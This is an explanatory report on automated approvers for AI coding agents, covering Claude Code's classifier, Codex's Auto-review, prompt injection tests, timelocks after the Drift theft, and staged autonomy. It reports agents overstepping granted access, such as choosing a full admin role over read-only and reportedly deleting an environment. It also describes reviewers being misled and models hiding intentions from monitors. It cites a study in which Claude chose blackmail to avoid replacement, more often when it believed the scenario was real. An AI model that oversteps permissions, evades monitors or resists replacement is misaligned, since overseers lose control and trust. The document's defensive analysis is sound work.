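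The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's CLAUDE.md file, which holds standing instructions. When Claude Code sends the request itself, it leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also leaves out the results of earlier commands, which may contain planted instructions. When Anthropic's engineers included both, the classifier did worse on their test of overeager actions. Given only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

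Under its instructions, the classifier must judge what a command would actually do and whether the user authorized it. By default, it treats only the working folder and the repository's existing remote copies as trusted. Its block list covers destroying data, sending data out, weakening security and avoiding review. The list also limits Claude's own role as an approver. Anthropic says auto mode normally blocks Claude from approving its own pull request or merging one that no human has approved.

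A user can clear most of these blocks with a message that names the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a forced push would overwrite. Some blocks are "hard": the classifier should never approve the action, whatever the user says. Anthropic supplies only one hard block by default, against sending data, such as code or secrets, to untrusted destinations. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Even a hard block works only if the classifier recognizes the action, so it is less certain than an ordinary deny rule, which applies before the classifier runs.

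When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. When nobody is there to prompt, the action doesn't run and the agent carries on with other work, whereas an earlier version ended the run. Some approvals never reach the classifier. For example, if an organization requires a person's consent for a connected tool, the prompt goes directly to the user.

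### The billing-access case

The billing request mentioned earlier came close to being a decision about a grant. Claude chose a full administrative role instead of read-only access, and Anthropic says auto mode blocked the change after detecting that the role would have given more access than requested.

The classifier could make this comparison because it had both the request for read-only access and the command that assigned the role. It didn't have to judge whether anyone should get access to billing, because the person giving the instruction had already decided that. If that person had asked for the administrative role by name, the classifier would probably have allowed it, since a specific instruction can clear the default block on granting cloud permissions. The classifier doesn't check whether a colleague has agreed, so a company that wants a second approver for such roles has to require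 one in the cloud system itself.

Developers can also change the classifier's instructions by adding exceptions to their own settings. These exceptions can override the organization's ordinary block rules, so the person whose agent is under review can rewrite part of the approver's policy. To prevent this, an administrator has to use a hard block or, more reliably, a deny rule in managed settings. The classifier ignores exceptions in the repository's own settings files, because otherwise a downloaded project could supply its own exceptions.

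### Codex's Auto-review

The reviewing model in Codex, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains, has more to read than Claude Code's classifier:

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Actions that no rule has settled, apart from most reads and project edits | Actions that already need approval |
| What it reads | User's messages, agent's commands, project instructions | User's messages, agent's visible messages, relevant commands and their results |
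| Limit on blocks | Three in a row or 20 in a session | Three in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in one turn |
| What happens at the limit | The user gets the prompts again | Codex interrupts the turn |

The Codex reviewer can use the results of earlier commands to see where the agent got a file name or an address, which Claude Code's classifier often can't tell. But those results also expose the reviewer to any instructions a stranger has planted in them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in an OpenAI post, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands.

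Codex's reviewer rates the risk of each action. OpenAI says the policy denies critical risks and allows high ones only if the user has given enough authorization and no deny rule matches. If the review fails or runs out of time, the action doesn't run. A user can override a denial for one retry of the same action, but the reviewer also checks the retry and can deny it again, so it can block some actions even after the user has approved them.

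### How often the reviewers are wrong

Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post gives error rates from three tests:

| Test | Actions | Error measured | Quick answer only | Full check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' real use of Claude Code | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

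The 17% miss rate matters most for permission decisions, because those 52 actions came from an agent that exceeded the user's authorization while trying to help. The sample is small, so if the classifier missed nine of the 52, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, using the usual margin of error.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it took a request to "clean up the PR" as permission for a force push, or treated approval of one action as covering a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

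These figures are for an older classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code now uses Sonnet 5 by default, and Anthropic has strengthened the classifier with the help of Apollo Research, an AI safety company. In a two-week test, Apollo gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded and withheld others. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting, the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. Among the withheld attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary work.

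Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer for Codex correctly denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injection cases of the main kinds, but they don't say how many cases they used. The 90.3% figure doesn't show that the reviewer is better than Anthropic's classifier, which caught 83% of overeager actions, because Anthropic used 52 actions from real sessions rather than synthetic ones.

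Anthropic also paid the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare the two products against prompt injection. In July 2026, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The result is of limited use for comparing the approvers because, even with permission checks turned off, an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the Claude models, so the classifier had almost nothing to catch. With Full access, 19.03% of attempts succeeded against Codex, so Auto-review and the sandbox together prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

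### Why copies of one model aren't independent

The full check in Anthropic's table misses more dangerous actions than the quick answer alone. It adds a second, more careful look, but only at actions the first look flagged. The second look can therefore allow a dangerous action that the first would have blocked, but it can't catch one that the first missed. Anthropic accepted this in exchange for far fewer blocks on harmless work.

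A company could instead require every copy of a model to approve. How much this helps depends on whether the same bad requests fool all the copies. Suppose that bad request i fools one copy with probability pᵢ. If n copies judge it separately, it fools all of them with probability pᵢⁿ, and the share of bad requests that pass is the average of pᵢⁿ over the bad requests.

Suppose a model misses 17% of bad requests. If each bad request has the same 17% chance of getting past it, three copies will all miss a request only 0.17³, or 0.5%, of the time. But if 17 in every 100 bad requests get past the model every time and the other 83 never do, using three copies, or even 300, will still miss 17%. In an intermediate case, 14 in every 100 always get past it and each of the rest does so 3.5% of the time. One copy again misses 17%, and three copies together miss 14%.

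Copies of one model have the same training and usually read the same text, so most failures are likely to repeat across copies. Anthropic's misses seem to fit that pattern, because the classifier made one recognizable mistake about consent and new instructions didn't fix it. Anthropic doesn't report how often the classifier misses the same action twice.

The agent and its approver can also make the same errors. Both companies use their own models to review their own agents, and if Sonnet 5 is unavailable, Claude Code may use the session's own model as the classifier. A separate reviewer still has some value in that case. Trębacz and colleagues point out that the main agent is trying to finish a task, which creates pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. This separation helps when the agent is overeager, but not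 when both models wrongly believe that a cloud role is read-only.

Zhu recommends that agents reviewing consequential work have separate identities and contexts. Where shared blind spots matter, Zhu also recommends using different model families or fixed checks written in ordinary code. These recommendations are argued rather than tested, and models from different companies may still learn similar mistakes from similar data. A fixed check seems to be the safer second approver when the question has a definite answer. For example, a short program can look up whether a role includes write access, and it returns the same answer however persuasive the request is.

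### Speed, manipulation and responsibility

Automated approval saves people a lot of time. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 needed approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. People were therefore interrupted three times instead of 720. With fewer questions, an approver has more time for each one and could use some of the time saved to review requests for wider permissions.

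A model's attention also doesn't fade over a long session, unlike that of the testers in Anthropic's experiment. And a company can run the same difficult cases through a model after every change, as Anthropic did with Apollo's attacks. Repeating those tests with people would be slow and expensive.

The text an AI approver reads can still manipulate it. Anthropic's classifier avoids much of this by not reading web pages or the agent's explanations, but it does read CLAUDE.md, so anyone who can edit that file can try to influence both the approver and the agent. OpenAI's reviewer sees only the actions that need approval. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look benign, or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't see its actions. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims that its check protects against everything.

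It's also unclear who is responsible when an automated approver makes a mistake. The developer set the task, an administrator may have written some of the rules, and the supplier built the model and made it the default. The supplier can also replace the approver with a newer model, whereas AWS won't let an administrator change an approval team without a vote. OpenAI (2026) describes exporting Codex's approval decisions to a log, where security staff can see what the agent requested and how the reviewer responded. This helps them reconstruct a mistake, but the company still has to decide who is responsible for it.

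### From approving actions to widening grants

Once a user turns on Auto-review, an AI system can widen an agent's access within the limits the administrator has set. OpenAI calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant," but the reviewer also rules on `request_permissions` prompts, in which an agent asks for additional permissions while it is working. To prevent the reviewer from granting these permissions, a company can configure Codex to reject those prompts automatically while the reviewer still handles other requests.

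Claude Code has a narrower version. A sandboxed command can list the internet hosts it needs, and if the classifier approves, the sandbox opens those hosts only for that command.

The classifier reviews an action by comparing a command with the user's instructions, but an approver reviewing a lasting grant has to consider why the agent needs the access, how long it should last and what it adds to the agent's other permissions. Much of the case for the grant may come from the agent itself, and Anthropic withholds the agent's arguments from its classifier because they might persuade it. An AI approver for grants would have to either read some of those arguments, which would weaken that protection, or rely on evidence from other sources.

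*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe et al., 2026) describes a Microsoft design that keeps agents out of such decisions altogether. It governs more than 20 agents that help run a cloud network across hundreds of data centers. Each agent acts for a particular person and can never exceed that person's permissions. Agents can read from the core network systems but can't write to them, so to fix a fault, an agent has to hand the work to a *playbook*, a fixed sequence of steps that people have already reviewed and tested. The riskiest changes require multi-party approval for each operation, and an agent can't start the request.

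Malik and colleagues justify this ban on the principle that an agent should never be able to authorize its own high-risk operations. That is a reason to stop an agent from voting, but an agent that starts a request hasn't authorized anything if people make the decision. A better reason for the ban may be that somebody has to understand the request well enough to put their own name to it. The ban also keeps agents from flooding approvers with requests. But it delays work, especially at night, because the agent can't act at all unless the person it acts for has an active session.

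The system recorded no unauthorized writes in eight months and blocked all 47 attempts it detected to gain extra privileges. It also refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. These are the company's own figures, and undetected attempts wouldn't appear in them. They suggest the limits held, but they can't show whether AI approvers would have decided well, because the design has none.

Zhu, by contrast, lets reviewer agents approve work, grant permissions and revoke them. A reviewer stays inactive until the surrounding software gives it a case. It sees only the records for that case and can't widen its own scope. Agents that do the work can't approve it, and agents that monitor the work can raise an alarm or stop a task but can't grant permissions. A major or irreversible change needs a second approval, which can come from another reviewer agent, a fixed check or a person. If the second reviewer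 is a copy of the first, its approval may not be an independent check. While no person is available, only routine, reversible work that someone has approved in advance can continue.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a more limited set of powers. The deciding software can pause an action, change it, postpone it, undo it, reduce the agent's access or refer the matter to a person. None of these adds to the agent's authority, which is limited to what everyone in its chain of delegation has. This limit held in every trial of the core policy software, but Tallam didn't test a full system with working agents.

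The software team could apply this idea by giving an AI reviewer a veto over wider grants without counting its approval toward the quorum. The reviewer would block some good requests, but the same people would still have to approve every grant, so even if the reviewer failed completely, it couldn't let through anything they would have stopped. This holds only if people check as carefully as they would alone, and Cymek's experiment on shared monitoring gives some reason to doubt that they would.

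## What does a waiting period add, and what happens in an emergency?

A *timelock* is an enforced wait between when a change is approved and when it takes effect. Suppose the software team uses a 48-hour timelock, and its approvers agree at 10 a.m. on Monday to let the coding agent deploy to production. The system announces the change to everyone who might object, including the people who run the live service. The agent gets the permission at 10 a.m. on Wednesday unless somebody cancels the change first. During the wait, colleagues who never saw the request can object, and so can an approver who has second thoughts.

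A single grant can have several time limits, which are easy to confuse:

| Time limit | What it controls | What happens when it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Approval deadline | How long approvers have to answer | The request fails |
| Approval expiry | How long someone can use an approval already given | The approver has to approve again |
| Timelock | How soon an approved change can start | The change takes effect |
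| Grant expiry | How long the agent keeps the permission | The access ends |

AWS's 24-hour session sets a deadline for approval, and Microsoft's temporary roles expire after they are granted. Neither imposes a wait after the final approval. GitHub's wait timer comes closer because it holds each deployment for a set time. A timelock on a grant would instead delay when the agent gets permission to deploy.

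### The theft from Drift

Drift Protocol is an exchange on Solana, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together). A theft from the exchange in April 2026 began with a fraudulent grant that gave an outsider its administrator rights, though the case didn't concern an AI agent's permissions. A five-person Security Council controlled those rights, and any two members could approve a change.

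According to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), the attacker started preparing on March 11 by creating a worthless token and trading it back and forth to give it a price history near $1. The attacker also sent council members misleading signing requests. By March 23, at least two of the five had apparently signed.

A signature on Solana normally expires within 60 to 90 seconds, as the security firm OtterSec (2025) had explained more than a year before the attack. The attacker got around this with a *durable nonce*, a stored value that replaces the usual time marker in a transaction and keeps the signed transaction valid until somebody changes the value. People also use durable nonces legitimately, to sign transactions on offline computers.

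On March 27, Drift moved the council to a new setup because its membership was changing. The move invalidated the signatures the attacker had collected. The new setup required two approvals out of five and had a timelock of zero. By March 30, the attacker had two approvals again. Blockaid's *$285M Gone* reports that four of the five members were new. BlockSec suggests that members may approve administrative requests more readily during a changeover because they expect such requests.

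At about 16:05 UTC on April 1, a minute after Drift made a routine test withdrawal, the attacker submitted two stored transactions within a few seconds. The first proposed transferring administrator rights and recorded one approval. The second added the other approval and carried out the transfer. The attacker then made the exchange accept the worthless token as collateral at an inflated price, raised the withdrawal limits and borrowed real assets against it. The 31 withdrawals took about 12 minutes.

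Drift first put the loss at about $280 million, according to Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026), and later raised the figure to $295 million. Drift (2026) says that the security company Mandiant attributed the attack to a North Korean group.

The attacker met the quorum by getting two real members to sign, which was all the rule required. BlockSec says nobody had stolen their keys, but the members hadn't understood what they were approving. The rule was also weak. If each of five approvers independently has a 10% chance of accepting a bad request, a 2-of-5 rule passes about 8% of bad requests, compared with 0.9% under a 3-of-5 rule. The real odds were probably worse, because this attacker could choose whom to deceive and try again.

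### What a delay or an expiry would have changed

With a 24-hour timelock, the transfer would have appeared as pending on the public ledger on April 1 and taken effect on April 2. The two members might have found out what they had signed, and the other three could have objected. BlockSec and Blockaid argue that a delay would have given people time to step in. Blockaid sells an automated approver, so it has a reason to describe the theft as preventable.

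Even with a delay, somebody would have had to notice the attack in time to stop it. Durable nonce accounts linked to council members had been visible on the ledger since March 23. QuillAudits, which sells monitoring, says its system would have flagged them, but nobody stopped the attack. A pending transfer of administrator rights is much easier to recognize as dangerous than those accounts were, so a delay would probably have helped.

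Drift may have removed an earlier delay. TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist* and Range's *Inside the Drift Exploit* both say that the March 27 move eliminated one, but Drift's own accounts don't mention it. Either way, an organization should apply the existing timelock to any change that shortens it. Otherwise an attacker, or a team in a hurry, can set the delay to zero and then immediately take the action it was meant to hold up.

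Expiring approvals would also have hindered the attacker, because each signature would have been usable for only a minute or so and couldn't have been stored until a good moment. This might not have prevented the theft, since someone who could get new approvals within three days of the council's move might also have fooled two members in one afternoon. But an expiry limits the damage from a single careless signature. Drift's signers didn't have that protection, and BlockSec points out that they couldn't withdraw a signature themselves unless they controlled the stored value.

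Drift has since said that it will disable durable nonces for all signers and enforce timelocks on critical administrative actions, with real-time alerts. Signers will also have to use something other than the main signing screen to check what a transaction does. A draft proposal published on November 5, 2026, would end durable nonces across Solana, but no earlier than May 5, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Solana Draft Would End Durable Nonces No Earlier Than May 5, 2027* (2026).

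An approval for an AI agent can also become outdated during a wait, for example if the supplier replaces the model. But a very short expiry doesn't work well with a timelock, since an approval that lapsed after 15 minutes would be invalid long before a 48-hour wait ended. A team could require all its approvers to sign within a short period and then treat their joint decision as valid during the wait. Just before the permission takes effect, the system should check that the request, the model and the tools are still the ones they approved. If any of these has changed, the approvers should start again.

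### How long should the wait be?

Suppose that watchers notice a bad change at a steady rate of r per hour. The chance that nobody has noticed it after d hours is exp(−rd), so the chance that somebody notices during the delay is

1 − exp(−rd).

If people take 24 hours on average to notice a change, a 24-hour delay gives a 63% chance of catching it, and a 48-hour delay gives an 86% chance.

| Average time to notice | 4-hour delay | 24-hour delay | 48-hour delay |
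|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 86% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 24 hours | 15% | 63% | 86% |
| One week | 2% | 13% | 25% |
| Nobody is watching | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Halving the time people take to notice a bad request helps as much as doubling the delay, and it doesn't hold up good requests. Security firms that analyzed the Drift theft mostly recommended longer delays. Four Pillars, a research firm, proposed at least 48 hours for changes to core settings, while Blockaid proposed at least 24 hours for all administrative operations and 48 to 72 hours for some of them.

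Using Drift's own response time in the formula would be a mistake. Four Pillars reports that Drift publicly warned its users about two hours after the attack began, and Drift's *Recovery Plan for Affected Users* records that it paused the exchange at 18:31:47 UTC. But by then people were reacting to missing money, which is much easier to notice than a pending change. A company could get a better estimate by announcing harmless test changes that ought to raise an objection and timing how long it takes to arrive.

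The formula also leaves out the time between noticing a change and stopping it. If it takes six hours to reach someone who can cancel the change, watchers must notice it within the first 18 hours of a 24-hour delay, and the chance of stopping it falls from 63% to 53%. Watchers also won't notice at a steady rate if the company announces a change on Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday.

Some bad changes will look harmless no matter how long people have to review them. If half of the bad changes would fool every reviewer, people couldn't catch more than half, even with an endless delay. An announcement that the agent is getting "updated project settings" would probably fool most people. They could more easily see a reason to object if it said the agent will be able to read web pages, change the code and release it to customers.

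Waiting has a cost, and good grants bear most of it. Suppose that one grant in 100 is bad, that a bad grant does $50,000 of damage, and that each hour of waiting costs $10 in lost work. A 24-hour delay prevents an average of $316 of damage per grant and costs $240. A second day prevents only another $116 of damage and costs another $240. If p is the chance that a grant is bad, L the damage and c the hourly cost of waiting, the best delay is

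d = (1/r) ln(pLr/c),

which gives about 18 hours here. If a bad grant would do $500,000 of damage, the best delay rises to about 73 hours. When pLr is smaller than c, no delay is worth having, which is probably the case for permission to run a code formatter.

These numbers are only illustrations, but they suggest that a company should base the delay on how much damage a grant could do and whether anyone could undo it. Hardly anyone could undo the damage at Drift, where victims were getting back about one cent on the dollar by October 2026 (Stone, 2026, *Drift Hacker Moves $61M in Ether Through Tornado Cash*). A delay at Wormhole, a service that moves assets between blockchains, held two of the attacker's transfers until late July. They were worth about $5 million at the prices Drift used to calculate its losses, less than 2% of what the attacker took.

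Removing a permission should normally take effect at once. If the team discovers that the agent is sending code to a stranger, a 48-hour wait before revoking its access would let the leak continue.

### Acting before approval

A timelock delays a change even after people have approved it. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) suggest nearly the reverse, which they call speculative execution for authorization. An agent would take a tentative action before anyone approved it, and the system would undo the action if the approver later refused. They suggest this for long-running tasks, where stopping at every sensitive step would make the agent impractically slow but full autonomy would be too risky.

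It's an untested idea in a research agenda. Gekker and colleagues say designers would have to decide which actions are reversible, limit the burden of undoing them, and find a way to show an approver a whole chain of actions.

For the software team's three requests, whether the agent could start before the approver decides depends on how much of its work can be undone. An agent with write access could start early by saving its changes to a separate branch, which the team would delete if the approver refused. Internet access would have to wait, because nobody can recall code that the agent has already sent out. Deployment is only partly reversible, since the team can restore the previous version of the software but not a customer's order that the new version lost.

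If the agent keeps working while it waits for an answer, the amount of work that might have to be undone also grows. If an approver refuses the third of 40 steps, the system may have to discard everything the agent built on it. An approver who knows this may say yes to avoid the waste. The team could limit the problem by letting the agent take only a few tentative steps at a time and treating silence as a refusal. Even then, tentative steps are safest in a sandbox, where the agent can prepare a change without affecting anyone else.

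### Emergency access

*Emergency access* is a way to bypass normal approval in urgent cases, with heavy logging and later review. Engineers often call it "breakglass", after fire alarms that are set off by breaking a glass cover. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a faulty update that makes a company's authorization system deny access to people who should have it. The engineers can't get permission to repair the system through the system itself, so they need a way around it.

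Barrett and colleagues would generally allow only the engineers responsible for keeping a service running to use this route. In some cases, the engineers must also be in a specific room with extra physical security. The company should monitor every use closely, and the teams that may need the route should test it regularly so that they find any problems before an outage.

They recommend temporary access in general, such as group memberships that expire or access that lasts for an engineer's on-call shift, but they don't set a standard time limit for emergency access. A company could likewise end emergency access automatically after an hour or when the engineers close the incident, whichever comes first.

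Emergency access can still be limited or supervised. For an urgent repair, Barrett and colleagues suggest requiring a coworker's approval for each command, restricting the engineer to the affected machines, or using a computer without internet access. A coworker who is already working on the outage can usually review a command quickly.

A team at Google might review the past week's emergency access at its regular meeting. Teammates know the work, so they can spot a colleague who keeps using emergency access to reach something the job doesn't require. Frequent use for the same task may also mean that engineers lack a safer everyday tool for it. A central team looks for signs of an outside attack across the whole company, because any one team may see only a small part of the attack. These reviews need detailed logs, since a log showing only that an engineer opened a command session doesn't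 show what the engineer did.

Barrett and colleagues warn that emergency access can become routine if nobody takes the reviews seriously. Long approval delays could make this more likely, because people will have a strong incentive to call their request urgent if the normal route takes three days.

Drift's council was an emergency body. According to Blockaid, it was meant to act without waiting for a vote of the exchange's wider community, and Drift kept the quorum low and the delay at zero so the council could move quickly. That's reasonable for pausing an exchange during an attack, but the same two signatures were also enough to hand over administrator rights, which can almost always wait a day. An emergency group should be able to stop things immediately but not to give away permanent control.

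### Should an agent ever get emergency access?

An outage at 3 a.m. is the best argument for allowing emergency permissions. A coding agent can read thousands of log entries and try a fix before the on-call engineer finds the right page of the manual, and customers suffer while the agent waits for permission. A ban on emergency permissions could also backfire, because an engineer under pressure may run the agent under their own account. An official route would at least let the company limit the agent's access and record what it did.

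But an attacker may be able to fake an emergency. An agent that reads error messages or web pages could encounter a planted warning that the service will fail unless the agent gets administrator rights immediately. People in a hurry would be less likely to notice that the request made no sense. The agent could then do a great deal of damage before anyone reviewed its work, as the 12 minutes of withdrawals from Drift suggest.

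Later review may also be a weaker safeguard for agents than for engineers. Google's team meetings work partly through peer pressure, which discourages engineers from using emergency access casually, and there's little reason to expect the same effect on an agent. Its owners could change its instructions or permissions, but only after a bad incident had already done damage.

The Kiro outage, in which an agent reportedly used engineers' broad permissions to delete an environment, is also a warning about emergency access. Emergency access would deliberately give an agent similarly broad permissions when engineers have even less attention to spare.

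The case against is stronger for broad access, which the agent doesn't need in most emergencies. The on-call engineer can use the emergency access while the agent reads the logs and suggests commands. For predictable faults, the team can also approve a few repairs in advance, such as restoring the last working version of the software. The agent could then run those at any hour without broader access.

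Some unfamiliar faults develop too quickly for a person to enter every command. If a company allows an agent extra access for these, only an engineer, not the agent, should be able to start it. The access should cover only the affected machines, end automatically, and not let the agent change permissions or delete logs. Someone other than that engineer should review the session the next working day. If the agent regularly needs the same access, the team should make an ordinary request for it, with the usual approvers and waiting period.

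## What evidence should justify a wider grant?

Approvers need evidence of how an agent behaves to judge a request for wider access. One way to collect it is *staged autonomy*, in which an agent starts with narrow access and gets more after building a good record. Official guidance also favors phased deployment. But the approver still has to decide on the new access using a record of what the agent did with narrower access.

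### Levels named after the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to work without its user. It describes five levels:

| Level | User's role | How a coding agent might work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The developer plans the work, and the agent helps on request |
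| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the developer can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the developer can only read its logs or switch it off |

These levels measure how independently an agent works, not what it can access. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy, while one with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has less. A team could therefore move its agent from Level 3 to Level 4 without giving it new access, or connect it to the internet without changing its level.

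The essay treats an agent's level of autonomy as a design choice, so it doesn't require the agent to build up a track record before moving to a higher level. It proposes *autonomy certificates* instead. A developer would give an outside body, such as a government institute, nonprofit or company, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The outside body would run its own private tests before issuing a certificate. The certificate would set the highest permitted level for one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment.

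A certificate could assure a company that an agent will stop for approval, but not that its work is safe. The essay also doesn't specify who in the company decides whether the agent may work at the level its certificate allows.

A further problem is that the essay's proposed test largely measures ability, although the essay argues that developers should choose autonomy separately from ability. The agent first tries a set of tasks alone, and testers add more help in each round until it reaches a passing score. An agent that passes without help counts as Level 5, but a company might still want to supervise it, even if it can finish every task alone.

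### From intern to principal

*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) suggests who should authorize each level of autonomy for an AI agent. Reavis is chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. A business owner could approve an agent that asks before every action. An agent that carries out approved plans would also need the security team's agreement, and one that decides for itself within fixed boundaries might need a review board. Senior executives would have to accept the risk of an agent that people only monitor. Reavis offers this as a draft for discussion, and the proposal doesn't specify what evidence these people should see before an agent moves up a level.

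*The Agentic Trust Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) sets out the evidence needed for a wider grant and who must approve it. An Intern agent only reads and reports. A Junior agent proposes actions for a person to approve, a Senior agent acts and then notifies people, and a Principal agent works alone within an agreed domain.

| Promotion to | Minimum time at the level below | Accuracy | Security checks | Who must approve |
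|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 2 weeks | No threshold | Vulnerability assessment and configuration audit | Technical owner and business owner |
| Senior | 4 weeks | Over 95% | Also a penetration test | Also the security team |
| Principal | 8 weeks | Over 99% | Also adversarial testing | Also the risk committee |

Every promotion also requires a record free of critical incidents and evidence that the agent is useful to the business.

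The framework specifies who approves promotions but is less clear about changes within a level. A Principal agent may request temporary extra privileges, but the framework's description doesn't specify who grants them. An agent might get internet access without a promotion, since even an Intern may read from authorized sources and somebody could authorize more of them. Adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to mislead the agent, comes only before the last promotion, which is late for an agent that reads web pages.

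The 95% threshold is also weak evidence. For a Junior agent, it applies to the share of recommendations that people accept, and users already approve the great majority of Claude Code's prompts. An agent could pass because nobody was reading its requests. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* warns that a misaligned agent could exploit inattentive users to gain more autonomy. A company would learn more by having someone other than the usual approver check a random sample of the agent's recommendations.

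The Cloud Security Alliance describes a healthcare IT team whose agent passed the threshold within about a month, but it doesn't identify the team or give the number of recommendations. Without that number, it's hard to tell how much the result proves.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has the same chance p of failing each task, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

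(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If an agent completes n tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean tasks, the bound is 1%. An agent that fails 1% of the time would get through 300 tasks without a failure about once in 20 attempts. At 1,000 tasks a day, that agent would fail about ten times a day.

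| Clean tasks | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at 1,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | Up to 100 a day |
| 300 | 1% | Up to 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Up to 1 every ten days |

The true failure rate may be far lower than the bound, but a short record can't rule out the higher rate. With one failure in its record, the agent would need about 470 tasks, instead of 300, to support the same 1% bound.

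A minimum time is therefore not enough by itself, and a promotion rule should also set a minimum number of tasks. An agent that releases code twice a week makes 16 releases in eight weeks, and 16 clean releases are compatible with a failure rate as high as 17%. An agent that handles 1,000 small tasks a day completes 56,000 in the same period, and if all of them succeed, that upper bound falls to about 0.005%.

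The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only half of the failures, 300 tasks with no noticed failures support a bound of 2% instead of 1%.

### When the record doesn't match the new work

An agent's record under narrow access doesn't show how it will behave with wider access. If the software team's coding agent has summarized code correctly 300 times without an internet connection, the team still hasn't observed how the agent handles a stranger's web page. The team therefore has no data for estimating how often the agent would fail at that.

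The record may also lack hard cases. Suppose one web page in 500 contains a planted instruction. An agent that reads 300 pages has a 55% chance of never meeting one, so its record may be clean only because nobody tried to mislead it. Testers can plant instructions themselves, as Trajectory Labs did in the test described earlier, where none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. By the rule of three, similar attempts could still succeed about 0.4% of the time. Attackers also don't choose their methods at random, and they can reuse one that works.

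Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell tests from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Tests of agents were easier to recognize than tests of chatbots.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, also from 2025, suggests that a model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested. In a fictional scenario, Claude Opus 4 could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and the researchers asked it to consider whether the situation was real. It chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so something else may explain part of the gap. Both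 studies used models that are now old, but more capable models seem likely to recognize more tests.

Running the same test more often doesn't help if the agent can recognize it. If an agent fails 0.01% of the time in tests it recognizes and 2% of the time in real work, even 30,000 of those tests will measure only the 0.01% rate. Replaying tasks from the team's own records may make a test harder to recognize. Supervised real work is better evidence still, although an agent may also behave more carefully when it can tell a person is checking each step.

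### Permits for driverless cars

California has a longer-established system for granting autonomy in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test autonomous vehicles on public roads and later deploy them. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the current rules on April 28, 2026. For an ordinary passenger car meant to drive itself without anyone at the wheel, the stages are:

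| Stage | What the company must provide first |
|---|---|
| Testing with a driver ready to take over | Trials in controlled conditions, qualified test drivers and a safety case |
| Testing with nobody in the driver's seat | 50,000 miles of testing with a driver, reports of system failures, collisions and hard braking, and a safety case |
| Deployment | 50,000 miles of driverless testing, reports of collisions, hard braking and cars that got stuck in traffic, and a safety case |

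A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. Self-driving heavy trucks must log 500,000 miles at each testing stage. Aurora and Kodiak received the first truck-testing permits in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to repeal the rules (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

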